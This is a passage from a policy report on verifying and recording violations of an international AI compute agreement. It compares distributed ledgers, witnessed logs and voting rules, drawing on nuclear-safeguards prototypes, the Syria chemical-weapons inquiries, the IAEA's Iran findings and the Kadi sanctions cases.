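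If A refuses, B takes the case to the joint commission. If the commission meets twice a year, B could wait up to six months for a meeting. In that time, the same 2,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the 10^26 limit in the first example. The agreement should therefore allow emergency meetings within days.

At the meeting, A might produce repair orders that satisfy B, and both states would close the case in their own records. If A produced nothing, it would still record "maintenance, closed", while B would record "unresolved, possible training". If the readings had gone to many states, as they do in the test-ban system, an outside institute could publish its own analysis, though like NORSAR it might be unable to tell which state was right.

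B could accuse A in its yearly compliance report, and A could call the accusation groundless. B could also stop sending A its own data. A would then have good reason to stop as well, and if it did, B would no longer receive data on the other 98,000 chips and still would not know what the 2,000 had been doing.

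## Can a distributed ledger replace a trusted record keeper?

When A and B kept separate records, A could close its March case as "maintenance" while B left it open as "possible training". A distributed ledger gives its members one shared record that no single body controls. Each member holds a copy, and a new entry counts only after enough members approve it.

Some ledgers, including the one behind Bitcoin, are open to anyone with an internet connection. States would probably want a permissioned ledger, which admits only named members and can give each of them different rights to read and write. To add an entry, a member signs it and sends it to the validators, the members who approve entries. The validators check it against rules that all members agreed on beforehand, for example that only a chip's registered owner may report moving it. Once enough validators approve, every member adds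 the entry to its own copy of the ledger. The software groups entries into blocks and puts the hash of each block into the next one, forming a "blockchain". Members can therefore detect any later change, as they can with an append-only log.

### Five votes out of seven

A validator can fail by losing its connection. It can also cheat, for example by approving one version of an entry for some members and a contradictory version for others. If up to *f* of the *n* validators may be faulty in either way, the standard rule is that the ledger can cope only if

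*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

If up to *f* of a ledger's *n* validators may be faulty, the ledger cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* approvals, because the faulty validators may stay silent. But two contradictory entries must never both get that many approvals. Any two groups of *n* − *f* validators share at least *n* − 2*f* members, and up to *f* of those may dishonestly approve both entries. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

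A ledger with seven states can therefore tolerate two faulty ones if each entry needs five approvals. Any two groups of five share at least three states, so at least one honest state belongs to both and will refuse to approve a contradiction. If only four approvals were needed, two cheating states could approve "case closed" with two honest states and "case open" with two other honest states, and both entries would pass.

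The rule assumes that messages can arrive late, so nobody can tell a slow validator from one that refuses to answer. That seems a safe assumption among rival governments.

| Validators | Faulty validators tolerated | Approvals needed | Abstentions that block an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 19 | 6 | 13 | 7 |

The last column describes what is in effect a veto. If three of the seven states abstain together, only four remain, and the ledger halts even without an attack. The four could restart it by dropping the entry that the other three oppose, but that would give the three what they wanted. A would therefore need only two other states to help it keep an accusation out of the record. Adding members barely helps, because a little over a third of them can still block an entry. If the United States and China were the only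 validators, each would have a veto, and the ledger would add little to an ordinary exchange of signed hashes.

Getting an accusation into such a ledger could be harder than getting a special inspection under MIRI's draft treaty. The inspection needs eight votes on a 15-member council, or 53%, while the ledger entry needs five out of seven, or 71%.

The members could promise to approve every properly formatted entry, whatever they thought of its content. Three states that wanted to block an accusation would then have to break their promise. But they could blame a broken connection for the missing approvals, and the other members would have trouble proving otherwise.

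### A Finnish trial without the vote

SLAFKA, a prototype for Finland's nuclear accounts, is one of the best-documented trials of a ledger for treaty records. Finland's nuclear safety authority, STUK, built it with the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. They launched it in Helsinki on 10 March 2020.

Finland had practical reasons to try a distributed ledger. It plans to bury spent nuclear fuel more than 400 metres underground over about a century, and inspectors cannot go down to check it afterwards, so the records have to be reliable. The existing reporting system also had weaknesses. According to the Stimson Center's report on the trial, plant operators sent their reports to the European Commission by unencrypted email. The Finnish, European and international inspectorates did not compare their totals, so an error could go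 unnoticed for a long time.

SLAFKA used fictional data and six fictional participants: two power companies, a company that ran the underground store, and three regulators (national, regional and global). Each batch of nuclear material had a number, and the ledger recorded its weight, composition, form, location and owner. A shipped batch appeared as "in transit" until the recipient accepted it. The recipient could not change the weight while accepting the batch and had to record any difference in a separate entry. Every change cancelled the mark showing that a regulator had verified the batch, and only a regulator could restore the mark.

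The trial showed that software could enforce detailed access rules. Companies saw only their own batches and batches in transit to them, while the global regulator saw every batch but not its exact position within a site. Regulators could also see changes as companies entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report.

But SLAFKA did not test voting, because only the computer that proposed an entry confirmed it. The developers left out approval rules partly because nobody had worked out what rules the real parties would want. They also did not try to make the prototype secure. All the companies were in Finland, and the software could not delete a batch that left the country, so it recorded the Finnish regulator as the owner, although the regulator had never owned any fuel.

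The Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* quotes a STUK official as saying that blockchain lets authorities verify that data is "correct and unchanged". The full report supports only the claim that they can verify data is unchanged. It acknowledges that wrong information on a blockchain is still wrong, and that inspectors still have to visit.

An earlier prototype from the same group, SLUMBAT, did include two countries. *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards* (Yu, Putra and colleagues, 2021) tests it on a scenario in which one country supplies the other with nuclear fuel while national and international regulators watch. UNSW's *Supporting ASNO and IAEA in new technologies for nuclear safeguards* describes a later project, a model ledger that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A regulator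 could then follow nuclear material without learning the exact quantities.

### Matching shipments between countries

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, chose a narrower task, matching the reports the IAEA receives when one site sends nuclear material and another receives it. The IAEA's software matches 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones, and analysts match the rest by hand.

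In *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019) describe a ledger they built that tries to match each report as soon as it arrives. Two reports must first agree on basics such as the batch name and the element. The software starts from a score of 1 and subtracts penalties for differences in weight, date and number of items. Users choose how heavily to penalize each difference and how much of it to ignore. For example, dates up to 60 days apart carry no penalty under the initial settings. A pair that scores high enough is "matched", while a lower score produces a "partial" match that shows an inspector what to ask about.

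Frazar and colleagues found three possible benefits. Instant matching could reveal missing material sooner, the scores could help inspectors plan their visits, and a permanent record of the matching could increase confidence in the IAEA's conclusions. They acknowledged that existing workflow software could provide the first two, and credited only the third to the blockchain, because nobody could alter the record unnoticed. But an append-only log has that property too, so none of the three benefits depends on a vote.

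The prototype was also not a real distributed system, because two people could not use the same ledger independently from two computers. To find matches, the national authorities had to be able to read each other's records, which Frazar and colleagues said would not be feasible under today's safeguards.

The laboratory had earlier considered seven uses for a ledger. The IAEA's non-compliance process is the closest of these to a violation record, but the laboratory chose transit matching for the prototype because it met six of the laboratory's eight criteria.

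### Would governments accept one?

In June 2019 the laboratory, the Stimson Center and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security held a two-day workshop in Vienna to find out whether IAEA members would accept such a system. Fifteen people from nine member states attended, including plant operators, national authorities and diplomats.

According to *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2019), existing safeguards agreements would allow a ledger, but politics at the IAEA would probably be a harder problem than the law. Opinions changed a good deal during the workshop the paper describes. At the start, 45% of those surveyed thought a ledger offered significant benefits, and at the end all of them did. At first, 76% thought the IAEA was best placed to pay for research, but by the end 76% wanted national authorities to take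 the lead, possibly because a single state could experiment more cheaply and with less political trouble.

These figures are weak evidence about what governments would do. The organisers were researching ledgers, and the programme included an introduction to the technology and its commercial uses. Staff from blockchain companies also attended, and the survey seems to have included people from outside the nine delegations, since a group of 15 or fewer cannot yield 76%.

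The more sobering observations may be more reliable. Some states were still sending safeguards reports on paper, CDs or flash drives, often because their laws banned electronic submission. Operators were wary of reporting in real time because they normally had a month to check their figures first. Two much simpler surveillance tools had each taken the IAEA about five years to develop, test and deploy, and the organisers thought acceptance of a ledger could take almost a decade. More than seven years later, none of these prototypes appears to have entered routine use.

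### When every member can test its guesses

Each extra copy of a record gives someone another chance to study it. This can be a serious risk, as with ExTRUST, a proposed system for governments that stockpile secret software flaws.

Intelligence agencies keep security flaws secret so they can break into other countries' computers, but this also leaves the flaws unrepaired at home. If two states know about the same flaw, it is worth less to both, and they might agree to have it fixed. But neither wants to show the other its list of flaws. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) explores how to find the overlaps without a trusted third party.

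The first design used a permissioned blockchain. Each state describes a flaw in a standard form that gives the type of weakness, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. The state then puts a hash of that description on the ledger. If two states submit the same hash, the software reports a match.

However, a state can hash thousands of guesses, as B could with A's chip count, and look for the results in its own copy of the ledger. The other members never find out because this happens on the state's own computers. More detailed descriptions would be harder to guess, but two states would then be more likely to describe the same flaw differently and miss the match. A dishonest state could also resubmit another state's hash as its own, creating a false match that might persuade the other state to give up a flaw nobody else had.

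Reinhold and colleagues therefore turned to secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Each state enters its hashed list and adds random dummy entries up to an agreed length, which hides how many real flaws it listed. The computation tells each state which flaws on its list another participant also knows, but not which participant. The protocols that Reinhold and colleagues recommend protect the lists even if all but one of the participants cheat. A state can no longer test endless guesses alone, because it has to enter them in a joint run that limits the length of its list. However, the computers have to work together, so one that drops out can stop the calculation.

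A chip registry could have a similar leak. If it stored a hash of each chip's serial number and location, 20 million chips and 10,000 possible sites would give 200 billion combinations, which a single modern graphics card could hash in minutes. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a secret random number, as in a hash commitment. That fails in ExTRUST, because two states that know the same flaw can't choose the same number without first finding each other. It could work for chip sales, because the seller and buyer already know each other and can share the number.

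Encryption can protect the entries, but a validator that cannot read an entry cannot check its content. The members would have to give the validators access or use something like the zero-knowledge proofs proposed for verifying nuclear warheads. If they gave access, spies would have a target in every member's capital and would need to break into only the worst-defended one.

### A log with outside witnesses

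Much of what a ledger offers is available without a vote. One body could run an append-only log, and outside witnesses could sign each new root after checking that no earlier entries had been changed or removed. The witnesses would not need to read or judge the entries. For example, if states B and C both insist on Switzerland's signature, and Switzerland never signs two conflicting roots, the operator cannot show B and C different logs. Any state could also keep a full copy, so the record would survive if the operator shut down.

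Some of the voting arithmetic still applies. If readers trust no particular witness and want protection against any two dishonest ones out of seven, they again need five signatures, and three witnesses could block that by withholding theirs. But a witness signs the root of the whole log, so it cannot reject one accusation and approve everything else. The operator can also keep adding entries while signatures are missing, although readers have less assurance until enough witnesses sign.

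| | Permissioned ledger, seven validators | Append-only log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who can keep out an entry | Any three validators | The operator, unless the accuser can use another log |
| What others check first | Whatever the members' rules require | That nobody has changed the old entries |
| If three states stop taking part | No new entries | New entries continue, with fewer signatures |
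| If one holder shuts down | The others carry on | Copies survive, but someone else must run the log |

The log's main weakness is that its operator can refuse an entry. B could get around a refusal by filing the accusation in a second log, as certification authorities do with website certificates, or by running its own log and asking the same witnesses to sign.

A vote is most useful when two entries conflict and the members have to choose one. If a country sells the same emission unit to two buyers, only one sale can count. A violation record seldom has this problem, because country B's accusation and country A's reply can both stay in the record. Country A can prove the order by including the accusation's hash in its reply. The log with witnesses therefore looks like the better starting point, although no government has tried one for an AI agreement.

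### Ledgers in proposals for AI

Ledgers play a fairly small part in recent proposals for AI agreements. Ansari mentions a proposal to put chip serial numbers on a blockchain and rates chip registries in general as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have certified outside auditors check the accuracy of a chip registry. A blockchain registry would need these checks just as much. Scher and Thiergart think a central regulator could have a chip registry working in less than a year.

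A registry also needs a way to recognise each chip. Harack and colleagues suggest a secret key inside the chip or, if inspectors update the registry only occasionally, glitter glued to the chip and photographed. The glitter's pattern would be hard to copy. Neither method requires a distributed ledger.

Harack and colleagues propose a "model tenancy ledger", a list in a chip's own memory of the models loaded onto the chip and when each was loaded. An inspector could read the list on the spot, or the chip could send it in signed form, but it is not a record shared among states. They also describe a registry of AI models, with each model's fingerprint, maker, test results and training compute, but leave open where it should be kept and what technology it should use.

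*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines the two technologies, finds more promise in automatic penalties than in record-keeping. Developers would put down a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove that they had trained a model according to the agreed rules. The survey cautions that methods for proving this lag far behind what the most advanced models would require. Among states, if the seven validators had to approve each penalty, A and two allies could also save A's deposit by abstaining.

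Some lawyers working on registries for AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf) see little need for blockchain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that ties each agent's actions to known people. It argues that ordinary access controls are enough and that blockchain's distinctive features are "if anything, a detriment". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would allow either a conventional register or a distributed one. It puts more weight on the operator's independence from AI companies than on the type of register, and would make the operator answerable to a court or regulator. Such oversight works within one country, but the United States and China have no common court to supervise a register of their violations.

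### A's case on a seven-state ledger

Now suppose A, B and five other states are the validators of a ledger. On 6 March, B proposes the entry about A's 2,000 chips, with hashes of the electrical readings, A's one-word explanation and the status "unresolved anomaly".

If at least five states approve, all seven copies contain the same entry. The organisers of the Vienna workshop put the average processing time for such systems at five to ten minutes, so A would have little time to lobby the others unless the members allowed a waiting period. A could still write "maintenance, closed" in its own files but could no longer present that as the agreed record.

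If A and two allies abstain, the entry gets only four votes and fails. B can still publish its signed proposal and the four approvals, which would show that most members accepted it. With a log and witnesses, B could have filed the accusation without a vote, as long as one operator was willing to take it.

Even if the entry passes, B may want the members to declare A non-compliant. If that also takes five votes, A and its two allies can block it without pretending that their computers have failed, because states can honestly disagree about ambiguous readings. The case could then remain an "unresolved anomaly" for years. All seven copies of the ledger would be identical, but none would contain the job logs unless A supplied them.

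## Who may confirm that an entry is true?

Someone has to judge whether A trained a model on its 2,000 chips, because even seven identical copies of the entry about them would not show that. The job involves four powers, which an agreement can give to different bodies.

| Power | In A's case | In nuclear safeguards | In chemical attacks in Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting evidence | B hands over its electrical readings | The state, inspectors and other governments | Witnesses, governments and inspectors |
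| Certifying it technically | Experts confirm that the sensors worked and that the chips did undeclared work | IAEA staff | OPCW staff |
| Finding a breach | A body decides that the work broke A's inference-only declaration | The IAEA's Board of Governors | The OPCW's member states |
| Naming the culprit | Someone establishes whether A's government, a company, a customer or a hacker ran the job | Usually no separate step, because the state answers for its sites | A joint UN-OPCW inquiry until 2017, and an OPCW team after 2018 |

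Almost anyone can submit evidence, since others will check it. Certifying the evidence requires expertise, and ruling that a breach occurred requires legal authority. Identifying the violator becomes a separate task when the violator may not own the site of the violation. For example, a gas shell lands far from whoever fired it, and the owner of a data centre may rent its chips to strangers.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

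Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, after a deadly gas attack in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons and ingredients for destruction, but CounterVortex's *OPCW condemns Assad regime over chemical attacks* notes lasting doubts about whether it declared everything. The attacks continued. OPCW inspectors could confirm that an attack had taken place but not assign blame, according to DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018). In August 2015 the UN Security Council therefore created a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible, with support from both Russia and the United States.

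The inquiry then blamed Syria's government, a Russian ally, for some of the attacks. Russia rejected the findings and argued that the process needed substantial reform (Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). On 24 October 2017, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to extend the inquiry, while Russia and Bolivia voted against (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Any of the Council's five permanent members, including Russia, can veto a resolution, so the extension failed. It failed again by the same count on 16 November. The next day the Council failed to agree on a 30-day extension, and the inquiry's mandate ran out at midnight.

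Britain and 11 other states took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In the Security Council, Russia could have vetoed the proposal. On 27 June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, as Sanders-Zakre reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). Opponents had proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. Russia objected that the decision belonged to the United Nations, according to paNOW's *Watchdog gets authority to assign blame in chemical attacks*.

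The Security Council stopped naming culprits, while the OPCW did not, because the two bodies have different voting rules. Support was higher in the Security Council, where 85% of the states that voted yes or no were in favour, compared with 77% in the OPCW.

The dispute moved to the OPCW along with the power. Its review conference that autumn ended without an agreed document, partly because Syria opposed any reference to the old inquiry's findings (Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). In April 2020 the OPCW's new team concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017, which Syria and Russia denied. The OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. The OPCW could do little more, because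 only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state.

### The finding against Iran

In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared: Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. In June 2025, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or not given technically credible answers, and had tried to clean up the sites. The agency concluded that all three had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

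The inspectors collected the particles themselves, but some of the other evidence came from outside the IAEA. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) mentions satellite images of containers moving in and out of Turquzabad between 2010 and 2018. It adds that the IAEA has a complete copy of Iran's nuclear archive, which Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018.

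In its reply, circulated as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran pointed out that the agency listed a "third party" among its sources. It argued that the agency's main conclusions came entirely from Israeli claims and documents, and blamed sabotage for the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin. The complaint about sources has some force, because Israel was Iran's enemy and had a strong interest in the outcome, but it does not explain the particles. As evidence of sabotage, Iran offered what it called "substantive traces" and promised more documents.

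The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance without deciding between sabotage and a secret programme. It voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, on 12 June 2025 (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material. Iran had a duty to help inspectors explain the particles, whoever left them there. The board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons.

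An AI agreement could use the same approach. If it required A to hand over job logs within five days, missing the deadline would itself be a breach, and B could prove it without proving what the 2,000 chips were doing.

#### Consequences up to late 2026

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. The Israeli and American bombing of its nuclear sites began the day after the vote, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA (2026)). Later that year, the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended came back into force. When the board passed another critical resolution in November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

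The board reported the breach to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it. The 2025 resolution had left the timing open, and The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting required a separate vote. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes.

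In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, the IAEA inspected only one Iranian site, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The effect of the votes is hard to separate from that of the bombs, but the finding did not restore access.

Iran also justified keeping inspectors out by arguing that, because the United States sits on the IAEA's board, inspection results would reach Washington and might guide further attacks (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States and its European allies called this stonewalling. The same concern would matter in an AI agreement. An AI agency could reduce the risk by keeping raw evidence with its technical staff and giving the political body only their conclusions, but that body's members would then have to vote on evidence they could not check.

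### Majorities, vetoes and powerful allies

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the Syria inquiry | 11 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the Syria inquiry | 11 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members | Let the OPCW assign blame | 82 | 24 | Passed |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | Passed |
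| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | Passed |

Russia and China could not protect Iran on the IAEA's board, which needs only more votes for than against, so the many abstentions made no difference. On a distributed ledger, a group of 35 validators would need 24 approvals, and the abstentions would have blocked approval. Even the 23 votes in favor in September 2026 would have been one too few.

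Syria and Iran both needed an ally with a veto to protect them in the Security Council, but the United States and China, the two states that matter most to an AI agreement, have vetoes of their own. If the agreement relied on the Council for penalties, its members could punish almost any state except these two. The members would do better to make findings in a body without vetoes and choose penalties they can apply themselves, such as refusing to sell chips to a state that breaks the agreement.

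Majority votes have their own weakness, because governments vote partly according to their alliances. Only three states opposed each of the resolutions on Iran, but many more might hesitate to condemn a country that supplies their AI chips or buys most of their exports. The violation record should therefore show the technical certification separately from the vote, so that readers can recognise a well-supported case that failed for political reasons.

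### Who could judge the evidence for AI?

The United Nations brief on AI verification warns that it may be hard to find an auditor whom all parties trust. Each obvious candidate has a serious drawback.

| Candidate | Competence | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State inspectors | High in leading AI states, low in most others | Only what a rival allows | They work for the accuser |
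| International staff | Good only if the agency can afford AI engineers | Whatever the agreement grants | Members pay the budget and may press their own nationals |
| National AI institutes | Good at testing models | Good at home, poor abroad | They answer to the government under suspicion |
| Companies | The best knowledge of their own systems | Almost complete | Their business may depend on the result |
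| Independent scientists | Good at methods and public data | Little inside knowledge | Funders, nationality and published opinions |
| Whistleblowers | Detailed but often narrow | Inside the project | Grudges, rewards or another state's orders |
| AI systems | Fast with large volumes of data, less proven at judgement | Potentially everything in a sealed facility | The maker may have built in a bias |

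The drawbacks matter less if nobody holds all four powers. Whistleblowers and outside scientists can submit evidence even if they are biased, because others will test it. Albright's institute, for example, published satellite images of Iran clearing a suspected site at Lavisan-Shian, and the IAEA used them to ask for access, which it received in June 2004. But Albright and colleagues also argued for a referral to the Security Council before the 2025 vote, which is a good reason to use their evidence without letting them decide whether an entry is true.

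Companies could act as a first check as well as a source of information. In one scheme in the UN brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. Banks already check customers' identities in a similar way to prevent money laundering. The scheme gives little protection when the developer owns the chips, because the developer would then be checking itself.

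#### Direct and indirect verification

Harack and colleagues distinguish between direct verification, in which a state or an international body itself examines another state's conduct, and indirect verification, which goes through an intermediary. In one indirect method, an international organisation judges whether each state has put the agreed standards into its own law, much as international bodies do in civil aviation. States can also send experts to review each other, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

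Verifiers will probably prefer the direct kind because it gives them more reliable information, while Provers will prefer the indirect kind because it protects their secrets. Harack and colleagues do not choose between them.

The choice should probably depend on who is likely to cheat. If the agreement requires every company to run a safety test, a national AI institute may have good reasons to enforce it honestly. If A's government ordered the secret training, A's institute is the wrong body to investigate it, however good its staff are. B would need direct access or evidence from people whom A could not dismiss.

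### Do people need to see the secrets?

Confidential computing could let B's software test A's model and release only the result. Harack and colleagues consider whether people should inspect the material too. A person could notice something that a narrow test misses, or take over when the software raises an alarm. But a person's memory can't be wiped afterwards, as a computer's can. People may also add little to the review of a training dataset of several petabytes. They could contribute more with something short, such as a plan for how a model will be used.

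As a compromise, Harack and colleagues suggest having human assessors work inside a neutral data centre, where they see only what A has agreed to show them. For each judgement, the assessors send out a single bit meaning "compliant" or "not compliant", possibly using a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Afterwards, they might be barred for some years from working for any government or leading AI company. For the most sensitive secrets, they might have to live in a sealed location for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases.

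One-bit answers can still reveal a lot when combined. If B could choose the questions freely, 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one number out of a million, such as the exact number of chips in a secret project. A would therefore need to approve the questions in advance, and the agreement would need to limit how many B can ask.

An AI assessor avoids the memory problem, since its operators can erase its memory after each case. It could also read far more than any team of people. However, according to the UN brief, current methods cannot reliably verify the inner workings of advanced models to other parties. A could inspect the code that runs B's model and still not discover that training had biased the model against A. AI is therefore better suited to certifying narrow claims, such as that two training records match, because people or simpler programs can repeat a sample of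 the checks. Declaring a breach based on an AI system's judgment would be much harder to defend.

### Who checks the checkers?

Harack and colleagues want both sides to review the checking software before it runs. When B checks A, B may need to hide some of its test questions so that A cannot prepare for them, but A will then worry that the hidden part copies its secrets. In their scheme, A could run its own tests on B's hidden material and, if necessary, send in a human assessor.

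The equipment needs the same treatment. American and Soviet technicians jointly developed verification tools during the Cold War, and the parties to an AI agreement could do the same. They could also publish the designs and pay outsiders for every serious flaw they find. Harack and colleagues caution that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states.

People who handle the evidence are targets too. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. An AI company that knew which job logs inspectors wanted could prepare false ones before the inspection.

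Adding more checkers does not always help. If a certificate needs signatures from A's expert, B's expert and a neutral expert, A's expert can block it. Requiring only two of the three signatures removes that veto, but A will suspect that the neutral expert favours B. The parties would have to agree on the neutral expert before any case arose, when neither knew which side the choice would help.

### Triggers that need no accuser

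Even a well-designed panel can do nothing if nobody brings it a case. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection on another's territory at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it, so a few allies of the accused government cannot stop it. No member is known to have demanded one. Accusing another government strains diplomatic relations, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

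An automatic trigger, like the one in the Uppsala proposal, would remove that drawback. Harack and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, in which A, B and a third party each supply a device that hashes the same data centre traffic. If the hashes differ, all the parties receive an alert. Such a trigger works within seconds, treats American and Chinese sites alike, and lets a friendly government say it had no choice.

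The main objection is that states will not give up the decision. The IAEA's board kept control of when to report Iran, even though the agency's statute requires a report. It had reasons to do so. The resolution that found Iran in breach also supported the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran, and an automatic report could have damaged those talks. Governments will also fear that a faulty sensor could bring foreign inspectors to a military data centre. In addition, a cheat who knows the threshold can try to stay just below it.

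States have occasionally accepted something close to a trigger. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. No permanent member could therefore block the sanctions with a veto, and they did return in 2025 despite Russian and Chinese opposition. But Russia and China had given up their veto only over penalties on another country, and a government still had to start the process.

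The United States and China might be more willing to automate the steps that do little harm when triggered by mistake. For example, if 20 chips in one of A's groups raised alarms within a minute, A would have to commit to its job logs within an hour and send a sample to the secure facility within a day. By the earlier estimate, a large country would have about 20 false triggers a year. That many unnecessary requests for logs would be a nuisance, but that many unnecessary inspections by a rival might end the agreement. A finding of non-compliance would still need a vote, but A could no longer write the logs after learning what B suspected.

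## How can a state contest or correct an entry?

A single file, such as a saved copy of the partly trained model, could prove that A secretly trained a model on its 2,000 chips, but no single file could prove that A was only doing maintenance. If A hands over its repair orders, B can reply that A wrote them afterwards. B can also ask about A's other chips once A has accounted for these.

Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds to show that it lacks one. Verifiers can reduce the problem by keeping count of something limited, such as computing power. The more of A's computing B can account for, the less room there is for anything forbidden:

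possible hidden work ≤ total capacity − work accounted for

If A's evidence accounts for 95% of the 1.4 × 10^23 operations that its 2,000 chips could have performed, at most 7 × 10^21 remain unaccounted for, which is below the reporting threshold of 10^22 in MIRI's draft treaty. A would have shown that any training it did was too small to matter under that treaty. It would still be suspected of violating its own inference-only declaration, because it would not have proved that it trained nothing.

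### What an accused state can offer

| Offer | What it could show in A's case | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | That the racks contain newly replaced parts | The layout, equipment and security of the site | What the chips were doing in March |
| Job logs | Who started which jobs, and when | Customers, projects and working methods | Whether A wrote the logs later, unless it had already committed to them |
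| A repeated test | That the maintenance program produces the electrical pattern B saw | The program, and how A's chips behave under load | Whether A ran that program in March |

Suppose, for example, that B thinks maintenance and training are equally likely, and that real training would produce the maintenance pattern one time in five. If the repeated test matches, maintenance becomes five times as likely as training, a probability of 83%. A second, equally strong piece of evidence, independent of the test, would raise that to 96%. A recovered model file would instead prove that training took place.

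A refusal is hard to interpret because a state may be hiding something other than a violation. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Similarly, a state might refuse to show its computing logs because they name a military customer, even if every job in them was legal.

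Daley suggests a middle course for a US-China agreement, in which a jointly run technical office compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for "managed access" when something looks wrong. Under managed access, the host controls what visitors see, for example by covering unrelated equipment. The two states would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach, which would help an accused state know what accusation it had to answer.

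### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaida. UN members had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence. The committee decided by consensus, so any one of its 15 members could block a removal from the list.

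Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a Security Council decision. The court annulled Kadi's asset freeze but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU then sent Kadi the UN committee's short summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen.

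A lower EU court annulled the new freeze in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013. The Court of Justice accepted that security might justify withholding some evidence from Kadi, but held that the EU had to support at least one of its reasons in court. The EU had produced no evidence for the allegations that were specific enough for him to answer.

The judgments could lift the EU's freeze but could not remove Kadi from the UN list, and EU governments that obeyed the court risked disobeying the Security Council. The UN committee removed Kadi in October 2012, 11 years after listing him, following a review by an office that hadn't existed when he first sued.

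### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. According to *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021), a court was never a realistic option. The Ombudsperson instead gathers information from governments, questions the listed person and recommends whether the name should stay on the list.

Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list unless all 15 committee members vote to keep it or a member has the matter sent to the Security Council. Before then, a single member could block removal by objecting. As of May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

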